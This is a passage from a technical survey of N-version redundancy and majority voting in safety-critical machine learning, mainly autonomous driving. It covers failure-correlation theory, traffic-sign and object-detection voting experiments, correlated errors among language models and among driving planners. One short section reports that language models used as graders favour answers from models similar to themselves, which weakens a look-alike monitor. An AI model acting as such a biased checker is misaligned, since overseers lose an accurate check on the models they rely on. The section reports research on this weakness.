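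Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* (2024), state that the arrangement also matches a majority vote in its failure rate. If each part fails independently with probability ε, a bad result can arise in three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian wrongly approves: ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rightly rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too: ε²(1 − ε).
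- The primary is right, the guardian wrongly rejects it, and the fallback is wrong: ε²(1 − ε).

These add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, which is the two-out-of-three formula. If each part fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue in the same way against feeding all the sensors into one large network. In a small mathematical example, three signals have independent errors, and one is much harder to learn than the others. Separate training followed by a majority vote easily reaches an error of order ε². A single network trained on all three stays at an error of ε for a very long time, because it learns the easy signals first, and learning the hard one then reduces the training loss very little. The example supports separate training, but it assumes independent errors, and the errors of a real camera, radar and lidar would have to be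 independent too.

The guardian may approve the mistakes it should stop if it uses the same camera and similar training data as the primary. It may also reject a good proposal, though this does little harm if the fallback is good. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević discuss such wrong rejections for simpler pairs in which one unit commands and the other monitors.

Other developers have similar designs. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 switches to a safe fallback path if two or more sensor channels reject the car's current state. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines several AI perception models with a fallback that uses simpler, non-AI algorithms, which are less likely to make the same mistakes. In the comparison by Drago and colleagues, the safest design under standard assumptions had separate checkers for the primary and the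 fallback.

### Weighted and soft voting

Majority voting counts a poor model's vote the same as a good one's. Weighted voting weights each model's vote by its past performance. In soft voting, the models output probabilities instead of a single answer, and the voter adds them up.

Suppose two models each give a sign a 55% chance of being a 30 km/h limit and a 45% chance of being an 80 km/h limit, while a third gives 5% and 95%. A majority vote chooses 30. Soft voting adds the models' probabilities for each limit and chooses 80, which totals 1.85 against 1.15 for 30. The third model's high confidence changes the result, which is useful only if that confidence is justified.

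Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, compared these rules on German traffic signs. They trained three networks on the same images and rated every possible confusion by its danger, so that mistaking a speed limit of 30 for one of 80, for example, counted as serious. They used half of the 12,630 test images to set the weights, giving more weight to networks with fewer dangerous errors, and the other half to test the rules.

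| Model or voting rule | Correct | Serious errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 33 | 154 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 20 | 72 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 16 | 25 |
| Majority | 97.89% | 16 | 60 |
| Weighted | 98.16% | 16 | 25 |
| Soft | 98.34% | 15 | 52 |
| Weighted soft | 98.35% | 14 | 28 |

The majority vote did worse than the best network alone, partly because the system used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed, and AlexNet was the weakest. The weighted vote did exactly as well as EfficientNetB0 because it repeated that network's answers. EfficientNetB0 had received a weight of 0.573 in an earlier run, and a model with more than half the weight decides every vote. Weighted soft voting did best, but only by about 12 images and two serious errors.

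The choice of rule mattered more when the researchers altered the images slightly to mislead the networks. Under the stronger of two attack methods, majority voting's accuracy fell to 61.74%, and it made 338 serious errors. Weighted soft voting was only slightly more accurate, at 62.20%, but made only 48 serious errors.

### Several models and several inputs

Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019) adapted N-version programming, an older software engineering method in which separate teams write programs to the same specification. Machida pointed out that the same learned model can give different answers to slightly different pictures of the same scene, so a car could vary the input as well as the model, for instance by using two cameras at different angles.

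Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of images. Half of the images that mislead one model also mislead the other, and if one camera's image misleads a model, the second camera's image does so 40% of the time. The probability that both answers are wrong is then

- 10% for two models with one image
- 8% for one model with two images
- about 6% for two models with an image each.

Full independence would give 4%. In these figures, the system counts as successful if either answer is right. In practice, a voter cannot determine which of two different answers to use, so the gain is real only if the car can safely hold back when the answers disagree.

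*N-version Machine Learning System*, a web page from Machida's group at the University of Tsukuba's Laboratory for System Dependability, illustrates both approaches with 980 test images of handwritten zeros. One of the group's three models, a neural network, misclassified only three images. Two images were misclassified by all three models, so the other two models could correct at most one of the network's errors. When the group also gave the network noisy and slightly rotated copies of the images, it got only one image wrong in every version. This also took fewer resources than running three models.

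### Restoring the replicas

Output voting can fail as faults accumulate. If one replica's weights become corrupted and stay that way, a second fault can give the faulty replicas a majority. Wen and colleagues studied a system that prevents this by reloading replicas from a safe copy, one at a time, even if they seem healthy.

The researchers damaged each traffic-sign network by changing one weight in its first layer, which raised the average error rate from 6.3% to 24.0%. They then put these rates into a mathematical model, assuming that a healthy network becomes damaged after 25 minutes on average and stops responding after another 25, and that a reload takes half a second. The table shows how often the system avoided a wrong output.

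| Networks | Reload only after a breakdown | Also reload one every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

The results for three networks are probably too high, because they depend on the equation with the extra factor. Even so, a single network with regular reloads did better than three without them. Two networks did better than three because a pair gives no output when the two disagree, and the calculation does not count this as an error. Wen and colleagues note that this advantage disappears if giving no output is dangerous.

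Damage every 25 minutes is a severe assumption, meant to include deliberate attacks, so the benefit would be smaller for rare radiation faults. Reloading also restores the original trained weights, so any errors from training remain.

### Voting on detected objects

A camera image usually contains several objects, and each detector may find some and miss others. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares three ways to combine the results. The voter first groups detections of the same type whose outlines overlap enough. The affirmative rule then keeps every object that at least one detector reports, the consensus rule keeps those that at least half report, and the unanimous rule keeps only those that all report. The affirmative rule misses fewer pedestrians but accepts more that aren't there, and the unanimous rule does the reverse.

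They also propose two measures that set limits for any voting rule. The upper limit is the average share of objects that at least one detector judges correctly, since no vote can recover an object that every detector gets wrong. The lower limit is the share that all detectors judge correctly. In a driving simulator, they tested up to five different models on images from one camera, and one model on images from up to five cameras.

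| Number of models or cameras | Limits with different models | Limits with different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 72.5–90.4% | 76.7–84.5% |
| 3 | 70.0–93.2% | 73.9–86.7% |
| 5 | 62.8–95.6% | 68.7–90.3% |

Adding models raises the upper limit on accuracy, but a real voting rule achieves only part of that gain. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single model reached 0.588. Consensus voting scored 0.560 with three models, 0.609 with four and 0.559 with five. Adding cameras lowered the score under every rule, partly because the researchers judged all views by what the central camera could see.

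Adding a second model from the same family raised the upper limit from 80.6% to about 85%, while adding one with a different design raised it to as much as 92.2%.

### What voting does for each source of fault

The table applies these results to the four sources of silent faults. It assumes a two-out-of-three vote.

| Source | Three copies, one camera | Three versions, one camera | Three versions, separate sensors |
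|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware corruption | Outvoted | Outvoted | Outvoted |
| Software fault triggered by the input | Same error in all three | Outvoted if only one version has it | Outvoted if only one version has it |
| Bad input | Same error in all three | Usually wrong in all three | Outvoted if it affects only one sensor |
| Trained-in error | Same error in all three | Outvoted if only one version has it | Outvoted if only one version has it |

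Copies are enough to catch random hardware corruption, but voting on their outputs may help less than expected, because a control loop corrects some errors without a vote. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes 2,400 simulated GPU faults in a driving system. Of these, 1.9% silently changed the commands to the vehicle, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None of the silent changes led to a safety violation in the simulator, because the system received new sensor data 7.5 times a second, which kept the errors brief. Voting helps more when a corrupted weight stays in memory.

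Separate sensors protect against shared bad input better than separate models do. Copies of a model all repeat an error learned in training, as in the trailer example. Different versions can help, but the traffic-sign results suggest that they help only a little. If the three networks tested by Gao and colleagues had failed independently, at least two of them would have been wrong on about 0.3% of the images. A majority vote can be wrong only when at least two networks are wrong, and it was wrong on 2.11% of the images. The networks therefore failed together at least seven times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, although no one had tampered with the images and the three networks had different designs.

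## Why do separately built versions fail on the same inputs?

The three traffic-sign networks had different designs but often failed on the same images. Software engineers met this problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that these versions will tend to fail together when some inputs are harder than others. Many engineers had expected the versions to fail independently because the teams had no contact.

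### Difficulty

Suppose a very large number of teams each build a version of the example car's controller. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of these versions that fail on x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. The difficulty might be 0.0001 for a clear image of an empty road and 0.5 for the trailer at dusk.

Now an engineer picks two versions at random. On any one input their failures are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(x)². The inputs also arrive at random, so the overall failure rates are averages over all inputs, written E:

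- One version fails with probability p = E[θ].
- Both versions fail with probability E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability p². They fail together more often than that unless Var(θ) is zero, which requires all inputs to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Even versions that almost never fail can be strongly dependent if their few failures occur on the same inputs.

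The formula describes the average pair. A particular pair may do better, for example if its two versions fail on entirely different inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0.0001 on the other 99%.

- One version fails at a rate of 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0051.
- Two versions fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.0025.

Assuming that the two versions fail independently gives a joint failure probability of 0.0051² = 0.000026, which is about 96 times too low. They fail together more often because about 98% of failures occur on the hard inputs. If one version fails, the input is almost certainly hard, so the other has roughly an even chance of failing too.

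For a two-out-of-three vote, the formula for independent replicas gives a failure rate of 0.000078. The correct calculation applies that formula separately to the hard and easy inputs, then averages the results. On the hard inputs, the vote fails with probability 3 × 0.5² − 2 × 0.5³ = 0.5, the same as a single version. The easy inputs add almost nothing, so the overall rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0050. An engineer who assumed independence would expect voting to cut failures by a factor of about 65, but it prevents only 2% of them.

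The benefit of voting therefore depends on how concentrated the failures are. In every case in the table below, a single version fails on 0.5% of inputs, all of them hard ones.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Difficulty of those inputs | Failure rate of a three-version vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.0075% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0725% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 0.8 | 0.56% |

In the last row, the vote is worse than a single version. When θ is above one half, most versions are wrong and they outvote the minority that is right. Adding versions makes this worse. If θ is 0.6, a vote among three versions fails 64.8% of the time and a vote among five fails 68.3%, and the failure rate approaches 100% as more versions are added.

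If versions fail independently, voting improves reliability as long as their average failure rate is below one half. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this rule can fail when some inputs are harder than others, because most versions may fail on a few inputs even when the average failure rate is very low. They proved that voting helps on average if the probability that a version fails is at most one half on every input, although this condition is stricter than necessary. They also constructed a case in which the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose when more were added.

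The analysis uses invented but plausible difficulties, for lack of data on real ones. In one example, a single version fails twice in 10,000 cases and no input has a difficulty above 0.1. Using five versions cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but would cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence.

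### Different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams come from the same population and find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller extended it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, both fail with probability

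E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, Cov is negative, and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose versions from method A have a difficulty of 0.5 on 1% of inputs, all night scenes, and versions from method B have the same difficulty on a different 1%, all foggy scenes. Everywhere else the difficulty is 0.0001. Each version fails at a rate of 0.0051, but a version from A and a version from B fail together only about once in a million inputs, about 26 times less often than if their failures were independent. This depends on the two sets of hard inputs barely overlapping. If half of each set were hard for both methods, the joint rate would rise to 0.00125, or 48 times the independent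 rate.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They mention one experiment that produced it but call the case rather contrived. Their more modest practical advice is that if two methods are equally reliable but differ in which inputs are hard for their versions, a pair with one version from each method should fail together less often than a pair from a single method.

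This advice applies to pairs in which one correct version is enough, such as two separate shutdown systems for a reactor. For majority voting, different methods can make things worse, as this example shows:

- Method A always fails in rain and at night.
- Method B always fails at night and in low sun.
- Method C always fails in low sun and in rain.

If each condition makes up 1% of driving and the conditions never overlap, every version fails 2% of the time. A vote between A, B and C fails 3% of the time, because two of the three versions are wrong in each condition. Three versions from method A would fail only 2% of the time.

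### Twenty-seven student programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

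The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

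Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one missed a case in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs.

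Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it caused more than one program to fail on the same input in only eight cases.

### Shared failures without a shared mistake

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) explains how versions with different faults can fail in the same situations. Suppose a car should brake if at least one of several conditions is true. One version sometimes reports a pedestrian who is not there, and another sometimes reports a red light that is not there. Neither error matters if the car has to brake for another reason, so both faults show only when there is no other reason to brake.

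Suppose an internal error is visible only when there is no other reason to brake, which is 10% of the time in heavy traffic, and each version makes such an error independently 1% of the time. Each version then fails visibly in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% of cases. Both fail visibly together in 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001% of cases, ten times the 0.0001% expected if their visible failures were independent. In general, this factor is one divided by the share of cases in which errors are visible.

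Bishop suspects that the launch program is close to a worst case for this effect because it contains many "at least one of these" conditions. Other experiments found dependent failures even where such masking was rare. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions of a navigation program, the average group of three still failed a quarter as often as a single version. The main cause was nearly identical faults, which several teams introduced by misunderstanding the specification or the problem itself.

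The specification is a common source of shared faults because every team reads it. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. All the faults that remained after development came from gaps or ambiguities in the specification. Five of them affected only one version, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two affected two versions.

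A follow-up to that project also found pairs of faults that almost never caused failures together. In some pairs, one fault could only make an output a wrong 1 and the other could only make it a wrong 0, so at least one of the two versions was right on any given input.

### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs on their own. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models in total, and each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million inputs.

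In this experiment, language models wrote ordinary programs, which then ran without them. The experiment did not test trained controllers. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning also applies to separately trained controllers, since it requires only that versions be chosen at random and that inputs vary in difficulty. The experiment's measurements do not apply to controllers, so researchers have to measure the correlation between trained controllers' failures separately.

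Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The gap looks smaller than in 1986 because the worst program failed so often that many overlaps with it would occur by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 shared failures, while chance alone would produce about three.

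Most of the shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

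The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Ron and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of the 21 programs that had failed at least once, and found that 121 pairs had failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is only possible if 16 programs all failed on the same inputs and two others shared a different set of failing inputs.

The researchers then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three.

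| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures in the worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because voting cannot correct a mistake that at least two of the programs share.

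According to the published counts, the average group of three programs failed on 131 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.3 in a million if the programs had failed independently.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared faults to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits some of the smaller faults, such as those caused by an ambiguous description of how to compare angles. It is less convincing for the circle mistake, which they themselves describe as an incorrect shortcut. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought that none of the shared faults they described came from it.

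### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification might be unusual, so Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (July 2026) used many in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming contest problems. The models wrote in five languages and followed three kinds of instructions, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. As in the repetition of the Knight–Leveson experiment, the researchers tested programs rather than trained controllers.

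Programs that failed three basic tests were excluded. Among the remaining pairs of faulty programs, 65.9% shared significantly more failures on ordinary inputs than would be expected if the programs failed independently. On extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, the figure was 71.8%.

To measure the effect on voting, they divided the actual improvement by the improvement that independent failures would give. Suppose single programs are fully correct 80% of the time, and voting would raise this to 90% if they failed independently. If voting actually raises it to 84%, it gains 4 of the 10 possible percentage points, so the score is 0.4.

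| Programs in the vote | Fully correct | Share of the possible gain | Same share, all from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | – | – |
| 3 | 90% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Combining different models helped much more than combining languages, and changing the instructions made little difference. The best result came from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the least correlated failures of any two models. Groups of five programs drawn from these two models achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. For one pair of weaker models, voting with five programs made the results worse.

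Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. Many programs that failed on different inputs had the same underlying fault. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most took the same shortcut of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

The comparison with independence assumes that all tests in a category are equally hard. The researchers list this as a limitation because some of the shared failures may reflect harder tests. For Eckhardt and Lee, however, dependence arises from such differences in difficulty, and it weakens a vote whether or not the programs share a fault.

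Most of the twelve models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, were small or already dated by mid-2026. The stronger models had more distinctive failures, so the best current models might do better in combination. The study did not test this, and programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### Is redundancy still worth having?

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the 1986 experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these supporters of making inaccurate statements about it. Critics often objected that students had written the programs. Knight and Leveson had already noted in the original paper that the student with the most real-time programming experience produced several of the shared faults.

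Their conclusion was narrower than many later accounts suggest. They wrote that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that N-version programming never works. They did recommend waiting for more evidence before using it in systems where a failure could endanger lives.

The data from the 27 student programs also give a reason to favour voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. As Ron and colleagues summarise it, Les Hatton's *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) argues that several versions can give a useful gain even when they do not fail independently. Ron and colleagues regard their own results as confirming this.

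Both sides can therefore accept that separately built versions do not fail independently. Bishop, who considers software diversity a useful safeguard, writes that Knight and Leveson did the field a service by showing this. The two sides still disagree about whether extra versions are worth their cost, since a developer could spend the same money improving one version. Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to settle the question. They note that testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so its returns diminish, and another version may sometimes be the cheaper way to gain reliability.

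Airbus used separately built software versions in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

Bishop adds that voting works best when the versions are already good. He applies the two-out-of-three formula to the chance that a version has no faults. Three versions offer no advantage over one if that chance is 50%, but if it is 99%, the chance that at least two of the three have no faults is 99.97%. Careful development is therefore necessary even with several versions.

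Coding agents have made extra versions much cheaper, which strengthens Hatton's argument. But Nogueira and colleagues recommend testing the best single model before building a voting system, because no combination in their study outperformed the best model alone. GPT-OSS alone was fully correct 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini.

The two 2026 studies differ less on this than their conclusions suggest. Ron and colleagues compared voting with the average program, and no group of three could have beaten the 27 programs that never failed. The comparison with the best version matters only if the developer can identify that version, and ordinary acceptance tests may not be enough to do so. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and even one that fails on 10,469 in a million has a 12% chance.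 A developer who has to choose between versions based on such tests can use voting to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

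## How correlated are the errors of learned models, and can diversity reduce it?

Most measurements of shared errors in trained models come from language models that answer multiple-choice questions, because the answers of hundreds of models are public. Much less evidence comes from driving software.

### How to measure shared errors

How often two models agree is a misleading measure of how correlated their errors are, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. If two models err independently and each is right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of questions, compared with 25% if each is right half the time. The accurate pair looks much more alike, although neither pair has a shared cause of error.

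Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this by looking only at questions that both models got wrong and counting how often the two wrong answers matched. Suppose two versions of a driving model choose among four actions (brake, continue, steer left, steer right) in ten scenes:

| Scene | Correct action | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | brake | brake | brake |
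| 6 | brake | brake | continue |
| 7 | steer left | continue | steer left |
| 8 | brake | continue | continue |
| 9 | brake | continue | continue |
| 10 | steer right | steer left | continue |

Both models are wrong in scenes 8, 9 and 10, and they choose the same wrong action in two of these, so their agreement when both err is 2/3. If each had picked one of the three wrong actions at random, their agreement would average 1/3.

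This measure doesn't include how often both models err. They are both wrong in three of the ten scenes. Each model is wrong in four, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6 scenes on average. A designer needs the rate of joint errors as well as this measure, because two wrong answers win a three-version vote only if they match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, put both into one score, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

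score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones, and a positive score means they make similar mistakes. In the example, the models agree in seven of ten scenes, an observed agreement of 0.7. Independent models would both be right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and would choose the same wrong action with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.053. The expected agreement is therefore 0.413, and the score is 0.49.

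An older measure, error consistency, uses the same formula but counts any two wrong answers as agreement, which gives 0.58 here. The full version of CAPA also uses the probabilities the models assign to their answers. If one model gives "brake" 49% and another gives it 51%, their final answers may differ, but CAPA treats the two models as nearly alike.

### Stronger models, more similar mistakes

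Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards to measure how often two language models give the same answer when both are wrong. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would.

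More accurate models had more similar errors. In the published regression for Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. On HuggingFace the difference was 5 points. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. One possible reason is that a strong model makes few mistakes on easy questions, so most of its remaining errors are on questions with a plausible wrong answer.

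Models with more similar errors can still fail together less often if each model fails less often. Suppose a model fails on 20% of inputs and a second model also fails on 40% of those. Both then fail on 8% of inputs. If two better models each fail on 5% of inputs and the second fails on 80% of the inputs where the first does, both fail on 4%. The second model is less useful as a safeguard in the better pair, but that pair is still safer overall.

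A model is also a less reliable check on models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. A guardian that resembles its primary could have the same bias.

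### Predicting which models fail together

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looks for a way to predict joint failures from unrelated text. The study covers 38 models (703 pairs), including recent ones such as GPT-5.6.

They had each model write 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs. A compression program saves space by reusing patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated texts do. They then removed the part of the difference that came only from which characters the models used, leaving differences in how the models arranged those characters.

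To measure joint failures, they used ten sets of test questions and calculated how often two models gave the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them was wrong. They then subtracted the agreement expected by chance, allowing for wrong answers that most models tend to choose.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more had fewer joint failures on all ten test sets, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The link was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216, and statistically significant on only four sets. The corrected score for joint failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance. Differences in meaning alone hardly changed the score (0.141 and 0.139). Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models this way improves a vote.

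This correction is useful for comparing pairs of models, but it would understate the risk of joint failure in a controller. If every model tends to give the same wrong answer, no pair looks unusually correlated after the correction, even though all the models fail together. A safety estimate should therefore use the uncorrected rate of joint failure.

### Fifteen models and Colombian law

Correlated errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 reached only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

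Manrique and colleagues attribute the poor vote to correlated errors. Weak models also contributed. The worst answered only 57.7% of questions correctly, and the vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. But weakness alone does not explain the result, because the models' average accuracy was 74.6%, and a vote among 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

### A floor that more models cannot lower

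Most control outputs are numbers, so a study of numerical estimates is more relevant to the example car. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. When one model answered the same question several times, its answers varied practically at random around their average. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.827 across questions, or 0.64 to 0.67 by methods less sensitive to extreme values.

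A faulty answer key can produce such a result, because every model that answers correctly then appears to make the same mistake. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing them changed the models' average error by only 5.3%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the standard formula for what averaging can achieve. If k models have errors of the same typical size, and every pair has the correlation ρ, their average has a mean squared error of

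ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

times that of one model. With ρ = 0.65, averaging 15 models leaves 67% of the error, and no number of models can bring it below 65%. With independent errors, 15 models would leave 7%.

The error rate of a majority vote has a similar floor. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it by assuming that each model errs when a mixture of shared and model-specific difficulty crosses a threshold. If every model is wrong 5% of the time and half of the variation in difficulty is shared, a vote among infinitely many models is still wrong about 1% of the time. If 80% is shared, the vote is wrong 3.3% of the time. Real difficulty may be distributed differently, but any shared part that can make most models err at once creates some floor.

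### Two driving planners

For physical control, the most useful published counts come from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence of Expert*. They studied planners, which are models that take a description of the surrounding traffic and output a path for the car to follow. They trained two designs, planTF and Pluto, several times each. Models of the same design shared an architecture and training data and differed only in the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They therefore count as different versions, but are about as similar as versions can be.

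The researchers tested them in a simulator on 1,118 scenarios from recorded traffic and counted the scenarios in which each model caused a collision or left the drivable area. The last column of this table gives the number of joint failures expected if the models failed independently, calculated from those counts. For planTF collisions, this number is 84 × 73 / 1,118 = 5.5.

| Planner and failure | First model | Second model | Both | Both, if independent |
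|---|---|---|---|---|
| planTF, collision | 84 | 73 | 38 | 5.5 |
| planTF, off the road | 36 | 42 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Pluto, collision | 42 | 43 | 23 | 1.6 |
| Pluto, off the road | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0.1 |

The two planTF models collided in the same scenario about seven times as often as independent models would, and the two Pluto models about 14 times as often. When one Pluto model collided, the other also did slightly more than half the time.

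Li and colleagues had two models plan alternate steps instead of voting. With Pluto, this reduced collisions from 39 to 9 in the scenarios where only one model had collided, but it prevented none in the 23 scenarios where both had. With planTF, collisions fell from 81 to 26 where only one model had collided, but only from 38 to 36 where both had. Alternating also caused four new collisions with Pluto and three with planTF.

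This evidence is thin because it covers only two designs, one pair of models for each, and one simulator in which the other vehicles replay recorded movements without reacting. Each model also drove its own way through the scenario, so two collisions in the same scenario may have happened at different moments and for different reasons. A voter compares outputs for the same image, and the collision counts do not measure how often both models would be wrong on the same image. They also do not cover planners from different developers.

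*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) compares eight differently built planners by type of scenario. When leaving a parking space, TCP, InterFuser and Diffusion-Planner scored below 2 out of 100, while four others, including CaRL, scored 100. In left turns at traffic lights, TCP and InterFuser again did badly, but Diffusion-Planner scored 100 and CaRL scored only 18. A vote among three planners that included both TCP and InterFuser would probably have failed in both situations, while a different three might have succeeded. These are average scores, so they do not show how often two planners failed in the same scenario.

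Difficult traffic can also make very different planners fail more often. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes software that alters recorded scenarios so that another vehicle behaves dangerously but a crash can still be avoided. The changes raised the failure rates of two learned planners by 5 to 15 percentage points, and raised a simpler reactive planner's rate from 1% to 8%. These are again separate rates for each planner.

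### Different training data

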